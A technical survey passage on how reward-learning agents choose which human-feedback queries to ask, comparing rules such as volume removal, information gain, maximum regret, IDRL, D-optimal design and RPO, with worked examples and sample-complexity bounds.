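Most earlier selection rules tried to learn the whole reward function. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights, constructs pairs of trajectories, and asks a person to compare the pair whose answer should eliminate the most probability. This rule is called volume removal.

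For a comparison of two trajectories, let p be the chance that the person picks the first one, averaged over all plausible weights. Volume removal scores the comparison by 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/2. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories have p = 1/2, so they get the highest score even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights. The rule works in practice only because the optimizer usually gets stuck on a more useful comparison, which may still be very hard to answer. For example, a robot that might move at any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

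Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the query with the highest information gain about the weights, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about it that would remain if the weights were known. For two identical trajectories, that is one bit minus one bit, or zero. If half of the plausible weights clearly favor one trajectory and half clearly favor the other, the information gain is one bit, because knowing the weights would make the answer predictable. Volume removal gives both comparisons the same score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that, in simulations of four tasks, choosing queries by information gain took fewer comparisons to learn the reward than volume removal did. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) extended the rule to nonlinear rewards.

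Bıyık and colleagues prove that choosing the best query one at a time gathers 99% as much information as the best planned sequence if it uses about 4.6 times as many queries. The proof assumes a finite pool of queries and ignores sampling errors. However, the guarantee covers information about all the weights, including those that don't affect the robot's behavior.

### Looking at behavior instead

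Many different sets of weights lead to the same behavior. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters.

Their rule, maximum regret, selects the two reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would hurt performance most. It samples a set of reward functions and finds the optimal path for each. For each pair, it calculates how badly the optimal path for one performs under the other, adds the same quantity with the roles reversed, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both reward functions. The person then compares the two paths from the pair with the highest score.

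Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain, using simulated teachers and ten comparisons per run. On the driving task with four features, the two rules produced equally good paths, although information gain gave more accurate weights. When they added more features, maximum regret brought most runs close to zero error after eight comparisons, while information gain made little progress after six. In a navigation task with 19 weights, nearly all runs with maximum regret converged after five comparisons. Maximum regret's queries were also easier to answer on the four-feature driving task, because they compare paths that differ a lot. The simulated teacher picked the better path 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain.

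Maximum regret only works for comparisons of complete trajectories that are optimal under some reward function, so it cannot be used to request a rating of the apple alone. Its score also does not account for how noisy the answer will be.

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues had already argued in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015) that a query should be judged by its effect on the policy. In their setting, a person rates whole trajectories. For each candidate trajectory, the robot updates its reward model with a hypothetical rating and computes the policy it would then adopt. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far this policy differs from the one it would adopt without the rating. The query rule, called expected policy divergence, is to ask about the trajectory with the largest expected difference, provided that the difference exceeds a threshold.

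On a simulated arm with five joints, Daniel and colleagues compared expected policy divergence with a standard rule that selects trajectories likely to beat the best one so far. Both reached similar rewards, but expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings because its queries stopped once the policy had settled.

The rule is slow to apply, since the robot has to compute a new policy for every query it considers. On a grid of 100 squares, choosing one square to ask about means solving about 100 planning problems, and choosing a pair of squares to compare means solving 4,950. A big change in the policy also may not be an improvement. A rating that would send the robot along a completely different route scores highly even if both routes are worth almost the same.

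### How IDRL picks a query

IDRL repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the current distribution and compute a near-optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies. This step is Thompson sampling, except that the agent uses the policies only to choose its queries.
2. For every pair of candidate policies π and π′, measure the uncertainty about the difference in return, V(π) − V(π′), by its entropy. Keep the most uncertain pair, π₁ and π₂.
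3. For every query in the pool, compute the information gain about V(π₁) − V(π₂), and send the teacher the query with the highest gain.
4. Update the distribution over reward functions with the answer.

When the queries run out, the agent trains a policy on the average of the remaining reward functions.

Step 3 uses the difference in return because a query can be informative about each policy's return without helping to show which policy is better. For example, the cherry changes both returns by the same amount.

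The candidate policies are only a sample. Lindner and colleagues draw five in most experiments with the exact version of their method, so a policy with a 10% chance of being optimal is missing from the list 59% of the time. It can still appear when the agent draws a new list.

### Why IDRL does not simply ask which policy is best

Lindner and colleagues reject the more obvious plan of choosing the query that gives the most information about which policy is optimal. They give two reasons. One is that the agent would have to keep a probability for every possible policy. A grid with 100 squares and five actions per square has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 70 digits.

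The other reason is that it may not matter which policy is best. Suppose red and green apples differ in value by 0.01 and apples and corn differ by 2, but the robot doesn't know which is better in either case. A query that settles either question provides one bit about which policy is best. But if the robot guesses instead, it loses 0.005 on average in the first case and 1 in the second.

IDRL considers the size of the difference when it picks a pair of policies in step 2. It can't do so in step 3, because information gain doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying every reward and any noise by ten leaves a query's information gain unchanged.

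### The formulas with a Gaussian process

Lindner and colleagues can compute both choices exactly if the reward model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated. If the kernel treats all pears as identical, for example, one rating of a pear applies to every pear on the grid.

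Let C be the covariance matrix of the rewards, and let u list how much more often π₁ is expected to visit each state than π₂, discounting later visits as usual. The variance of the difference in return is then

uᵀCu.

The entropy of a Gaussian variable increases with its variance, so step 2 amounts to choosing the pair with the largest variance.

For step 3, suppose the answer to a query is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights a, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The weights are a single 1 for a rating of one state, all ones for a rating of a trajectory, and a mixture of 1 and −1 for a comparison. The answer reduces the variance of the difference in return by

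(uᵀCa)² / (aᵀCa + σ²).

The information gain, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one. The best query is therefore the one that leaves the smallest variance.

In a real comparison, the teacher says which of two states they prefer but doesn't give a number. Lindner and colleagues code the answer as 1 if the teacher prefers the first state and −1 if they prefer the second. For rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, they assume the teacher prefers the first state with probability (1 + r₁ − r₂)/2. The average answer then equals the difference in reward, r₁ − r₂, and they treat the random variation around it as Gaussian noise.

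Neither formula includes the average reward. Suppose the difference in return has mean 10 and standard deviation 3 for one pair of policies, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for another. The apparently worse policy in the first pair has only about one chance in 2,300 of being better, but step 2 would still pick that pair because its variance is larger. Thompson sampling usually prevents this by leaving out policies that are almost certainly worse, but a list that the agent hasn't updated for a while may still contain them.

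### The food example in numbers

Suppose the robot's four food values are independent, with a prior variance of 1 for the cherry, apple and corn, and 4 for the pear. Each answer has a noise variance of 0.25. The two routes are the same except that one includes the apple and the other the corn, so the difference between their returns has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2.

Rating the apple reduces this variance by 1²/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, leaving 1.2. The information gain is ½ ln(2/1.2), or about 0.26 nats. The table compares this with other possible queries.

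| Query | Information about all rewards (nats) | Variance of the difference afterwards | Information about the difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rate the pear | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Rate the corn | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Rate the cherry and apple together | 1.10 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| State how much better the apple is than the corn | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

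If the robot can only ask about single foods, a rule for making the reward model accurate starts with the pear, because its value is the most uncertain, but that query doesn't affect the choice of route. IDRL starts with the apple or the corn. After the apple, a second apple rating would provide only 0.04 nats of information, while a corn rating would provide 0.55 nats, so IDRL selects the corn next. These two queries reduce the variance to 0.4. The accuracy rule needs four queries to reach that variance if it leaves the apple or the corn until last.

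Asking for the difference directly is better than asking for both ratings. The table assumes that the teacher states this difference as a number, with the same noise as before. An answer of just "apple" or "corn" can't give as much information, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats.

If the robot had to choose a route before asking anything, its return would be 0.56 lower on average than the better route's. The average loss is 0.21 after the apple rating and 0.06 after the corn rating. Rating the cherry and pear instead would leave it at 0.56.

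IDRL needs fewer ratings because it doesn't ask about the cherry and the pear, but it still needs many to estimate the difference between the apple and the corn precisely. After n ratings of each, the variance of that difference is 0.5/(n + 0.25), so the robot needs 100 ratings in total to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1, and 400 to bring it down to 0.05. The average loss falls faster than the standard deviation, roughly as 1/n, because the choices still uncertain after many ratings are mostly between routes of similar value.

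### The neural-network version

For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a neural network that learns from comparisons of short clips under the Bradley-Terry model. The network computes features for each state-action pair, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features. After training, the method treats the features as fixed and only the last layer's weights as uncertain. It uses a Laplace approximation, which represents the distribution of the weights as a Gaussian centered on the trained values, with a spread that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from those values.

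The earlier formulas then apply with small changes. The vector u now lists differences in expected features, and a lists the differences in total features between the two clips. If p is the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first clip, the comparison acts like a numerical answer with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). This variance is 4 when the teacher is equally likely to prefer either clip and about 21 when one has a 95% chance of being preferred. The best comparison therefore has an uncertain answer and is relevant to the choice between π₁ and π₂.

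Because the features are fixed, the approximation ignores any uncertainty about them. If the network has learned features that leave out something relevant in a clip, the estimated uncertainty may be too low.

Training new policies from scratch for every query would take too long, so this version keeps three candidate policies and periodically trains them further, alongside the main policy. It also scores all the available comparisons at once and sends the highest-scoring few, without checking whether they duplicate each other.

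### Results in small environments

In their 2021 experiments, Lindner and colleagues used only simulated teachers. The gridworld tests used 100 squares with random walls and 20 objects of 10 types, some of which the agent couldn't reach. IDRL found better policies than the other rules with the same number of queries, whether the teacher rated single squares or made comparisons.

Two other small environments isolate weaknesses of the competing rules. In one, the agent moves along a chain of 20 states but can't control its movement in the first 10. Rewards in the first half therefore matter less for choosing a policy, but a rule designed to make the reward model accurate still queries them. In the other, the agent chooses one of two paths and then moves back and forth at random. Every state on the lower path is worth 0.8. The upper path contains a state worth 0.91, but its five states average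 only 0.62. Expected improvement is designed to find the highest single reward, although the better path here is the one with the higher average.

Across these three environments, IDRL learned better policies than the other methods, even though its reward model usually had a larger average error than theirs. This is direct evidence for the idea behind the method, which is to choose queries that separate candidate policies.

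In the driving task, the pool contained all pairs of 200 policies, each optimal for a different random reward function. IDRL did best, but only slightly better than information gain about the reward. The reward has only five features, so learning all of it doesn't take much longer than learning the relevant part. Maximum regret did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues couldn't find out why, because the original code wasn't public.

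### The Corridor tasks

The largest gains came from two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A swimming robot in one task and a four-legged robot called Ant in the other had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The simulated teacher rated clips by how fast the robot moved toward the goal, and the reward model had 39 features, three for each cell. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, defined here as the shortfall in return compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

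| Rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |
| IDRL, updated 2 times | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |

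When updated after every query, IDRL reduced regret by about 80% for the swimmer and 85% for Ant compared with uniform sampling. Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. That method spread its queries along the whole corridor, while IDRL started with clips near the start and moved farther along as the learned policy began to travel.

The rows for IDRL also show how much the agent gains by reacting to the answers. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variances depend on which queries the agent has made but not on the teacher's answers, so the answers influence later queries only through new candidate policies. If the agent draws its candidates only once, at the start, it could choose all 20 queries then and send them as one batch. Fixed candidates already beat uniform sampling, but updating them after every answer lowers the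 regret from 7.6 to 2.4 for the swimmer and from 12 to 2.2 for Ant.

The task favors IDRL in one respect, because a rule that ignores the policy has many places to waste queries. The true reward changes only at the goal, where the rewarded direction reverses, but the reward model has to learn separate features for each cell. Lindner and colleagues designed the task because the standard MuJoCo walking tasks were too easy for a Gaussian process.

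### Standard MuJoCo tasks

The experiments tested the neural-network version on eight standard MuJoCo tasks, with 1,400 comparisons per run and five random seeds per task. The teacher compared clips of 40 timesteps, making a quarter of the comparisons before policy training began and the rest at a decreasing rate during training.

Averaged over the eight tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than sampling queries uniformly or choosing them by information gain about the reward. IDRL clearly did best on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and performed about the same as the other methods on Walker2d, a two-legged one. Uniform sampling did better than IDRL on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a running robot.

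Poor tuning probably doesn't explain IDRL's loss on HalfCheetah, because Lindner and colleagues tuned their settings only on that task. The averages also reflect both how IDRL chooses queries and which clips it can choose from. It can use clips from its candidate policies as well as the main one, so its pool is more varied than that of the other rules. In a control experiment without the extra clips, IDRL usually did worse, though it did better on the standard Swimmer task. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation comes from which clips are available. With only five runs per task, the results for single tasks are weak evidence for either effect.

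### Computing time against the teacher's time

IDRL needs far more computation than the simpler rules. In the Corridor tasks, a full run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other rules. A human teacher would have to wait an average of two hours between queries. Updating the candidate policies only once shortened the run to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for Ant, but lost much of the improvement. On the standard MuJoCo tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, while the others took about 20.

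Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard each answer is to get. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate a person could answer all 1,400 comparisons in one to two hours. Using 60 extra hours of computing to save part of that time makes little sense. It makes more sense if each rating requires a specialist's careful review or a laboratory test.

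The method also assumes that environment steps are easy to collect. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, the main policy and the three candidates each trained for 10 million timesteps, so IDRL used about 40 million steps while the other rules used 10 million. That many steps may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

### No bound on the number of queries

Lindner and colleagues don't prove how many queries IDRL needs, in the paper or its appendices. An appendix shows that, with finitely many states and fixed candidates, the task is a special case of transductive linear bandits, and that IDRL resembles an existing algorithm for that problem. That algorithm's guarantee doesn't carry over to IDRL, because IDRL builds its list of policies by Thompson sampling and chooses the pair of policies and the query separately. A guarantee doesn't follow from information-directed sampling either,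 which uses a similar measure of information but also counts the regret during learning.

The experiments can't fill this gap, because they show only that 20 queries were enough for two particular corridors and particular simulated teachers. The paper gives no way to estimate how many queries a different task would need if it had twice as many features or noisier answers.

### When the environment changes

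Skipping irrelevant rewards is risky if they become relevant later. After IDRL has queried the apple and the corn, the variance of the pear is still 4. If someone removes a wall and the robot can now reach the pear, those queries provide no information about whether it should go there. The rule that queried the pear first would have left the robot better prepared. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments. They suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies across a distribution of environments.

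Experiments by Wilde and colleagues show that this depends on the features. In the driving task, they moved the other car to create new situations. The quality of a learned path in the original situation predicted its quality in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy of the weights. In the navigation task, where each weight applied to one area of the map, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because a robot has no reason to learn what the person thinks of an area it has never needed to cross.

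*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose how to score the agreement between two reward functions, based on what the reward is for. The score could, for example, compare how they rank trajectories from the environment where the robot will eventually work. For each possible query, the method considers every answer, updates the distribution over reward functions accordingly, and computes how well two functions drawn from it would agree on average. It picks the query with the highest expected agreement. If the new grid makes the pear reachable, a score based on that grid gives the robot a reason to ask about the pear.

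The calculation doesn't require any policy. The method samples reward functions once per round and weights each pair by the probability that both would produce the answer in question. Ellis and colleagues tested it on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and real language data. They report that it improves on information gain by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

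## Query-selection rules with guarantees: experimental design and the information ratio

IDRL did well in most of its tests but comes with no bound on the number of queries. Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem, optimal experimental design, in which an experimenter can take only a limited number of noisy measurements and has to decide what to measure, and how often, to estimate certain quantities as precisely as possible. If those quantities are the differences in return between policies, the theory gives a rule for choosing reward queries and a bound on how many the learner needs.

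### The transductive linear bandit

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. A query with feature vector x returns x·θ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². A policy that collects the features z on average has a return of z·θ. The learner can measure only the query vectors but has to find the best policy vector. Fiez and co-authors named this problem the transductive linear bandit in 2019. Lindner and colleagues' task takes this form when there are finitely many states and the candidate policies are fixed.

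Let a plan spend a fraction λ(x) of its queries on x, and let A be the sum of λ(x)·xxᵀ over all queries. After n queries, the least-squares estimate of the difference in return between the best policy z⋆ and a competitor z has variance

σ² · (z⋆ − z)ᵀA⁻¹(z⋆ − z) / n.

To rule out the competitor, the learner needs a standard deviation well below the suboptimality gap g(z) = (z⋆ − z)·θ. The hardest competitor is therefore the one with the largest ratio of variance to squared gap, and the best plan makes that ratio as small as possible:

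ρ = min over λ of max over z ≠ z⋆ of (z⋆ − z)ᵀA⁻¹(z⋆ − z) / g(z)².

Any algorithm that finds the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on average, at least

2σ²ρ · ln(1/(2.4δ))

queries. With fewer, some other θ that makes a competitor the best policy would produce answers too similar to tell apart. A learner that knew the best plan could finish with about 2σ²ρ · ln(N/δ) queries, where N is the number of competitors to the best policy.

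The best plan depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know. Fiez and co-authors' algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, it spreads its queries to estimate the differences between the remaining policies about equally well. It then drops every policy that is clearly worse than another and doubles the target precision for the next round. The total number of queries is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound.

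### Two foods, one of them shared

Suppose a robot must choose the better of two routes with 95% probability. Both routes pass a cherry, and one also passes an apple worth 0.2. The noise variance is 0.25. The vector z⋆ − z has entry 0 for the cherry and 1 for the apple, so only the apple's value determines which route is better.

| Plan | ρ | At least | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the apple | 25 | 27 | 38 |
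| Split queries between cherry and apple | 50 | 53 | 75 |
| Rate each route's whole basket equally often | 100 | 106 | 150 |

The second plan wastes half its queries on the cherry. With 20 shared foods instead of one, a plan that spreads its queries evenly over all 21 foods needs 21 times as many as the plan that asks only about the apple. The third plan does worse than the second because every rating includes the cherry's value, and the robot has to subtract one noisy number from another to remove it. If the robot could only ask about the cherry alone or both foods together, queries about the cherry would no longer be wasted, because the robot would need them for the subtraction. Comparing the two routes removes the cherry's value automatically, but a yes/no answer is much noisier. With a Bradley-Terry teacher, the noise variance is about 4 and the minimum rises to about 420 comparisons.

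Suppose a third route collects the apple but skips the cherry, and the cherry is worth 1. The robot now has to learn about the cherry, but it needs only a rough estimate because the gap is five times as large. The best plan devotes one query in 26 to the cherry, and ρ rises only from 25 to 26. IDRL does not adjust for the size of the gap when it picks a pair of policies.

AceIRL, an algorithm published by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi in 2022, has a bound that also depends on gaps. It applies to inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent explores an unknown environment and observes what an expert would do there. AceIRL keeps a set of reward functions consistent with its observations and explores where they leave the most doubt about the policy. Its worst-case bound on samples matches that of active methods that can start a simulator in any state. The gap-dependent bound is lower when the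 suboptimal actions are clearly worse than the best ones. Both bounds count samples of the environment and the expert together, so neither gives a separate figure for the expert's time.

### Exploring before the first comparison

In the transductive bandit, the learner can query any vector on the list, but a reinforcement learning agent has to produce trajectories before it can ask for comparisons. Zhan and co-authors do this in phases, with a method they call reward-agnostic. The agent first explores without a reward until it can estimate the transitions. It then uses these estimates to look for pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered poorly. It runs these policies to collect pairs of trajectories, and only then asks the teacher to compare them. Finally, it fits the reward and computes a policy.

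This is experimental design with policies in place of measurements. The teacher's answers don't affect which trajectories the agent collects, so the teacher can receive all the comparisons in one batch. The agent can also reuse the trajectories for a teacher with different preferences if the features stay the same.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound for this method as

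(S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

up to logarithms, where κ again measures how flat the teacher's preference curve can get. The term with S and A pays for exploration, and the term with κ pays for the comparisons. With 100 states, four actions, ten features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the exploration term is 40 million and the comparison term is 250,000, leaving out constants. The comparison term doesn't grow with the number of states, as in Kong and Yang's bound, but it quadruples when ε is halved because no margin separates good answers from bad ones.

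The agent can't maximize its uncertainty about a pair of policies by planning backward, because that uncertainty doesn't split into a sum over steps. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximizing it over policies is intractable even with finitely many states.

### Random rewards instead of a hard search

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search by planning for a random reward, as Wu and Sun do. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), adds noise to the fitted weights θ and passes the noisy weights to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which returns a near-optimal policy for them. RPO compares successive policies in the same way as Wu and Sun's method.

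Wu and Sun's method needs a linear environment, whereas RPO works in any environment where some algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for a given reward. That algorithm's environment steps require no queries. The proof shows that the random reward is optimistic with at least a constant probability in each round, which is enough to keep the agent exploring.

The first version, for low regret, centers the noise on the current estimate of θ. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(κd³T) up to logarithms, so it grows with d^(3/2), compared with d³ in Wu and Sun's bound. The second version, for finding a good final policy, centers the noise on zero. The agent explores the combinations of features whose value is most uncertain, whether or not the teacher seems to prefer them, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. After about κd³/ε² comparisons, however, it can compute an ε-optimal policy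 from the average of its estimates.

The table compares this bound with two others for ten features and ε = 0.1, omitting constants and logarithms. The two values of κ correspond to Bradley-Terry teachers who judge returns that differ by at most 1 and at most 4.

| Method | Order of comparisons | κ = 5 | κ = 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | κd³/ε² | 500,000 | 5.7 million |
| Interface from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* | κ²d³/ε² | 2.5 million | 325 million |
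| Reward-agnostic collection | κ²d²/ε² | 250,000 | 32 million |

The extra factor of d comes from randomization. RPO's bound is still lower than the bound for reward-agnostic collection whenever κ is larger than d.

### Selecting from each batch

RPO needs a comparison in every round, which would keep a human teacher waiting for the next policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm that requests comparisons in batches. Let Σ be a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons so far, where x is the difference in features between the two trajectories. The agent collects pairs without querying them until querying all of them would raise the determinant of Σ by a fixed factor, such as two. It then builds a list of queries by repeatedly adding the pair with the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x and updating Σ, until the determinant reaches the value that querying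 every collected pair once would have given.

Suppose there are two features, and past comparisons leave Σ with 90 and 10 on its diagonal. The agent has collected 43 new pairs, of which 39 differ by one unit in feature 1 and four differ by one unit in feature 2. Asking about all 43 would raise the determinant from 900 to 1,806. The selection rule starts with feature 2 because past comparisons covered it less, and reaches 1,890 after 11 queries. But only four pairs differ in feature 2, so the teacher has to answer each one two or three times. The calculation counts every repetition as new evidence, although a person would probably repeat their first answer.

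Statisticians call this rule D-optimal design. Under a Gaussian model, the logarithm of the determinant measures information about all the weights, so the rule doesn't specifically target the weights that decide between policies. The pool partly makes up for this, because both trajectories come from policies that were near-optimal for a plausible reward, and any feature the trajectories share cancels out of x.

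The regret bound for the batched algorithm is the same as for RPO up to a constant factor, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a doubling rule, 10,000 rounds need at most about 166 batches. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer queries, and no theorem could for every problem, because Sekhari and colleagues proved that regret of order √T requires on the order of T queries in the worst case.

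The evidence that selection reduces the number of comparisons is experimental. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested three methods on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a simulated teacher and ten runs per method. RPO, the batched version without selection and the batched version with selection all came close to an agent trained on the true reward. The version with selection reached the highest return and needed far fewer comparisons than the others. However, balancing a pole is an easy task, and they compared D-optimal selection with asking about everything, not with other selection rules such as IDRL's.

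### When optimism asks the wrong question

A guarantee can also depend on which two options the learner compares. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this for algorithms that fine-tune language models. In the simplest version of the problem, the learner chooses among a few responses to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which is the model before fine-tuning. β is usually small. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons.

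One of these algorithms, VPO, compares two responses drawn from its current policy. It then chooses a reward function that fits the comparison results well and predicts a large improvement over a fixed calibration policy. This is meant to make the learner try responses that might be good.

Li and Yan construct a problem with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The calibration policy gives the good response more than half the time. If that response doesn't appear in the first comparison, the data contain no information about its reward. VPO can then increase the estimated improvement over the calibration policy by setting the good response's estimated reward to 0, which lowers the calibration policy's estimated value. It sets the estimate for one of the other responses to the maximum. Its next policy almost never produces the good response, so the teacher keeps comparing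 the two zero-reward responses, and the answers never correct the error.

With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round from the second until round exp(M/β)/2, where M is the largest possible reward. For M = 1, this is about 11,000 rounds when β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ when β = 0.02, so in the second case the algorithm never recovers in practice.

Drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy, as the related algorithms XPO and SELM do, is a possible repair, but it fails if the reference policy is poor. In Li and Yan's second example, the rewards are 0, M − 2 and M, and the reference policy produces the worthless response nearly every time. Both good responses then almost always win their comparisons, so the answers don't show which of them is better. If M is 10 and the reference policy produces each good response once in 10,000 times, the learner can lose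 at least 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds. This result is weaker than the first because the loss is small and the proof guarantees it only with probability 1/64.

Letting the calibration policy change fixes this. Li and Yan's algorithm measures the predicted improvement against its own latest policy and compares a response from that policy with one from the policy before it. The earlier policy in each pair improves as the learner does, and each comparison addresses the difference the learner was uncertain about. Wu and Sun's algorithm and RPO use the same pairing. The regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with factors polynomial in the number of responses and the largest reward. A poor reference policy matters little if β is small. For β = 0.02, the exponent is about 0.505, slightly above the 0.5 of √T.

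The proof covers only a single prompt with a finite number of responses. The algorithm also requests a comparison in every round, so it improves the choice of queries but doesn't make them less frequent. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors always requires a slightly slower rate in T.

### Nonlinear rewards and easier data

The bounds for RPO and reward-agnostic collection grow with the number of features d, so they are useless if the reward needs infinitely many features, as happens with the kernels that define a Gaussian process. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, assume that the reward and the transitions are smooth in the sense of a Matérn kernel, a common family with a smoothness parameter ν. Their algorithm, PROSTO, draws its exploration noise from a Gaussian process and uses one comparison per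 episode. They prove that its average loss per episode goes to zero for every kernel in the family and that it runs in polynomial time. It is the first algorithm with both properties for preferences in this setting.

The loss can fall very slowly, however. The regret over K episodes is of order

K^(1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))), where b = 1 + 2ν/d

and d is now the number of coordinates that describe a state and action. For ν = 2.5, the exponent is 0.80 with two coordinates, 0.92 with five and 0.97 with ten. According to the bound, halving the average loss takes about 33 times as many comparisons with two coordinates, 4,096 times as many with five and a billion times as many with ten. With linear rewards it takes four times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could achieve the best possible rate.

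Real data may also be easier than the worst case. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the learner represents each pair of responses by a vector x of features taken from the language model. It adds a bonus proportional to √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is a matrix built from the pairs the teacher has already compared, so pairs unlike those receive more weight in training. The theoretical size of the bonus depends on the determinant of Σ, and therefore on the comparisons that actually occurred.

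This can matter a lot when there are many features but the responses vary in only a few ways. After 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 directions, the logarithm of the determinant is about 460. If the comparisons are spread evenly over only five directions, it is about 38, and the confidence interval is roughly a third as wide. A bound that uses only the number of features would be the same in both cases.

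Zhang and colleagues also define a diversity condition for their regret bound. In every round, whatever the history, the expected value of xxᵀ must be at least γ in every direction. Σ then grows by about γ per round, and after t rounds the uncertainty about any pair has shrunk to roughly 1/√(γt). Since the vectors x have length at most 1, γ can't exceed 1/d. VPO violates the condition in Li and Yan's first example, where the good response almost never appears. The condition is also hard to maintain late in training, when both policies tend to produce similar responses and x is close to zero.

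### The information ratio

Experimental design decides how to gather information but doesn't account for what the agent loses while gathering it. Russo and Van Roy introduced a quantity in 2014 that connects the two. For a policy π in round t, the information ratio is

Γ = (expected regret of π in round t)² / (information gained in round t about a learning target).

The learning target might be the whole environment or just the identity of the best policy. Information-directed sampling chooses the policy with the lowest information ratio. It accepts high regret in a round if that round yields a lot of information about the target.

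Suppose one of eight closed boxes contains food worth 1 and the others are empty. In each round, the robot can open a box or read a list that shows which box is full. Thompson sampling draws a possible location for the food and opens that box. It never reads the list, because reading it earns nothing, wherever the food is. Opening a random box has an expected regret of 7/8 and provides 0.38 nats of information about the food's location, so its information ratio is about 2.0. Reading the list has a regret of 1 but provides all 2.08 nats, so its ratio is 0.48. Information-directed sampling reads the list and loses 1 in total, while Thompson sampling loses 3.5 on average.

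The regret bound takes only a few steps. Let Rₜ be the expected regret in round t and Iₜ the information gained. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, then Rₜ ≤ √(Γ·Iₜ). Adding this up over T rounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

R₁ + … + R_T ≤ √Γ · (√I₁ + … + √I_T) ≤ √(Γ · T · (I₁ + … + I_T)).

By the chain rule for mutual information, the gains add up, on average, to the total information that the agent's history contains about the target. That total can't exceed the target's entropy h, which is the uncertainty at the start. The average regret over the prior is therefore at most

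√(Γ · h · T).

For a bandit with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy showed that Thompson sampling has a ratio of at most A/2. Information-directed sampling minimizes the ratio, so its ratio is also at most A/2. If four actions are equally likely to be best, h is 1.39 nats and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 167. If the agent instead gives one action a 97% probability of being best and each of the others 1%, this limit falls to about 58, whereas a bound based only on the number of actions would not change.

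### Two uses of the word "information-directed"

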